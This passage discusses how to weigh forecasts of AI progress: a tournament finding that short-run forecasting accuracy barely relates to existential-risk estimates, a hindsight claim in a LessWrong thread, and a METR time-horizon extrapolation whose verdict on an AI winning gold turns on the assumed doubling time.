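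*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either group in the tournament towards the other's view of long-run threats. The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of those threats and found correlations close to zero. People who expected AI to be very dangerous were about as accurate as other participants on the questions that have resolved, so accuracy on questions like this one does not show whose views about the distant future to trust.

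Claims of foresight made after the event deserve less credit than any of the recorded forecasts. When OpenAI announced its result, one LessWrong commenter wrote that it was obviously going to happen. Others objected that the market had been at around 40 per cent. The commenter had bet on gold beforehand and made a small profit of 106 units of Manifold's play money, which is better evidence of foresight than the comment.

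In *TheBayesian's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, one commenter was surprised that an ordinary reasoning model had won gold, and someone replied by checking whether a known trend would have predicted it. The research group METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. OpenAI's o3 could complete 20-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. The person who replied assumed nine months of further progress, with the figure doubling every three months, and got 160 minutes, well above the average of 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. They concluded that the gold "wasn't much of a surprise at all". With a doubling time of six months, however, the same calculation gives 57 minutes and predicts no gold. The reply was written after the result was known, when it is easy to settle on a doubling time that fits.
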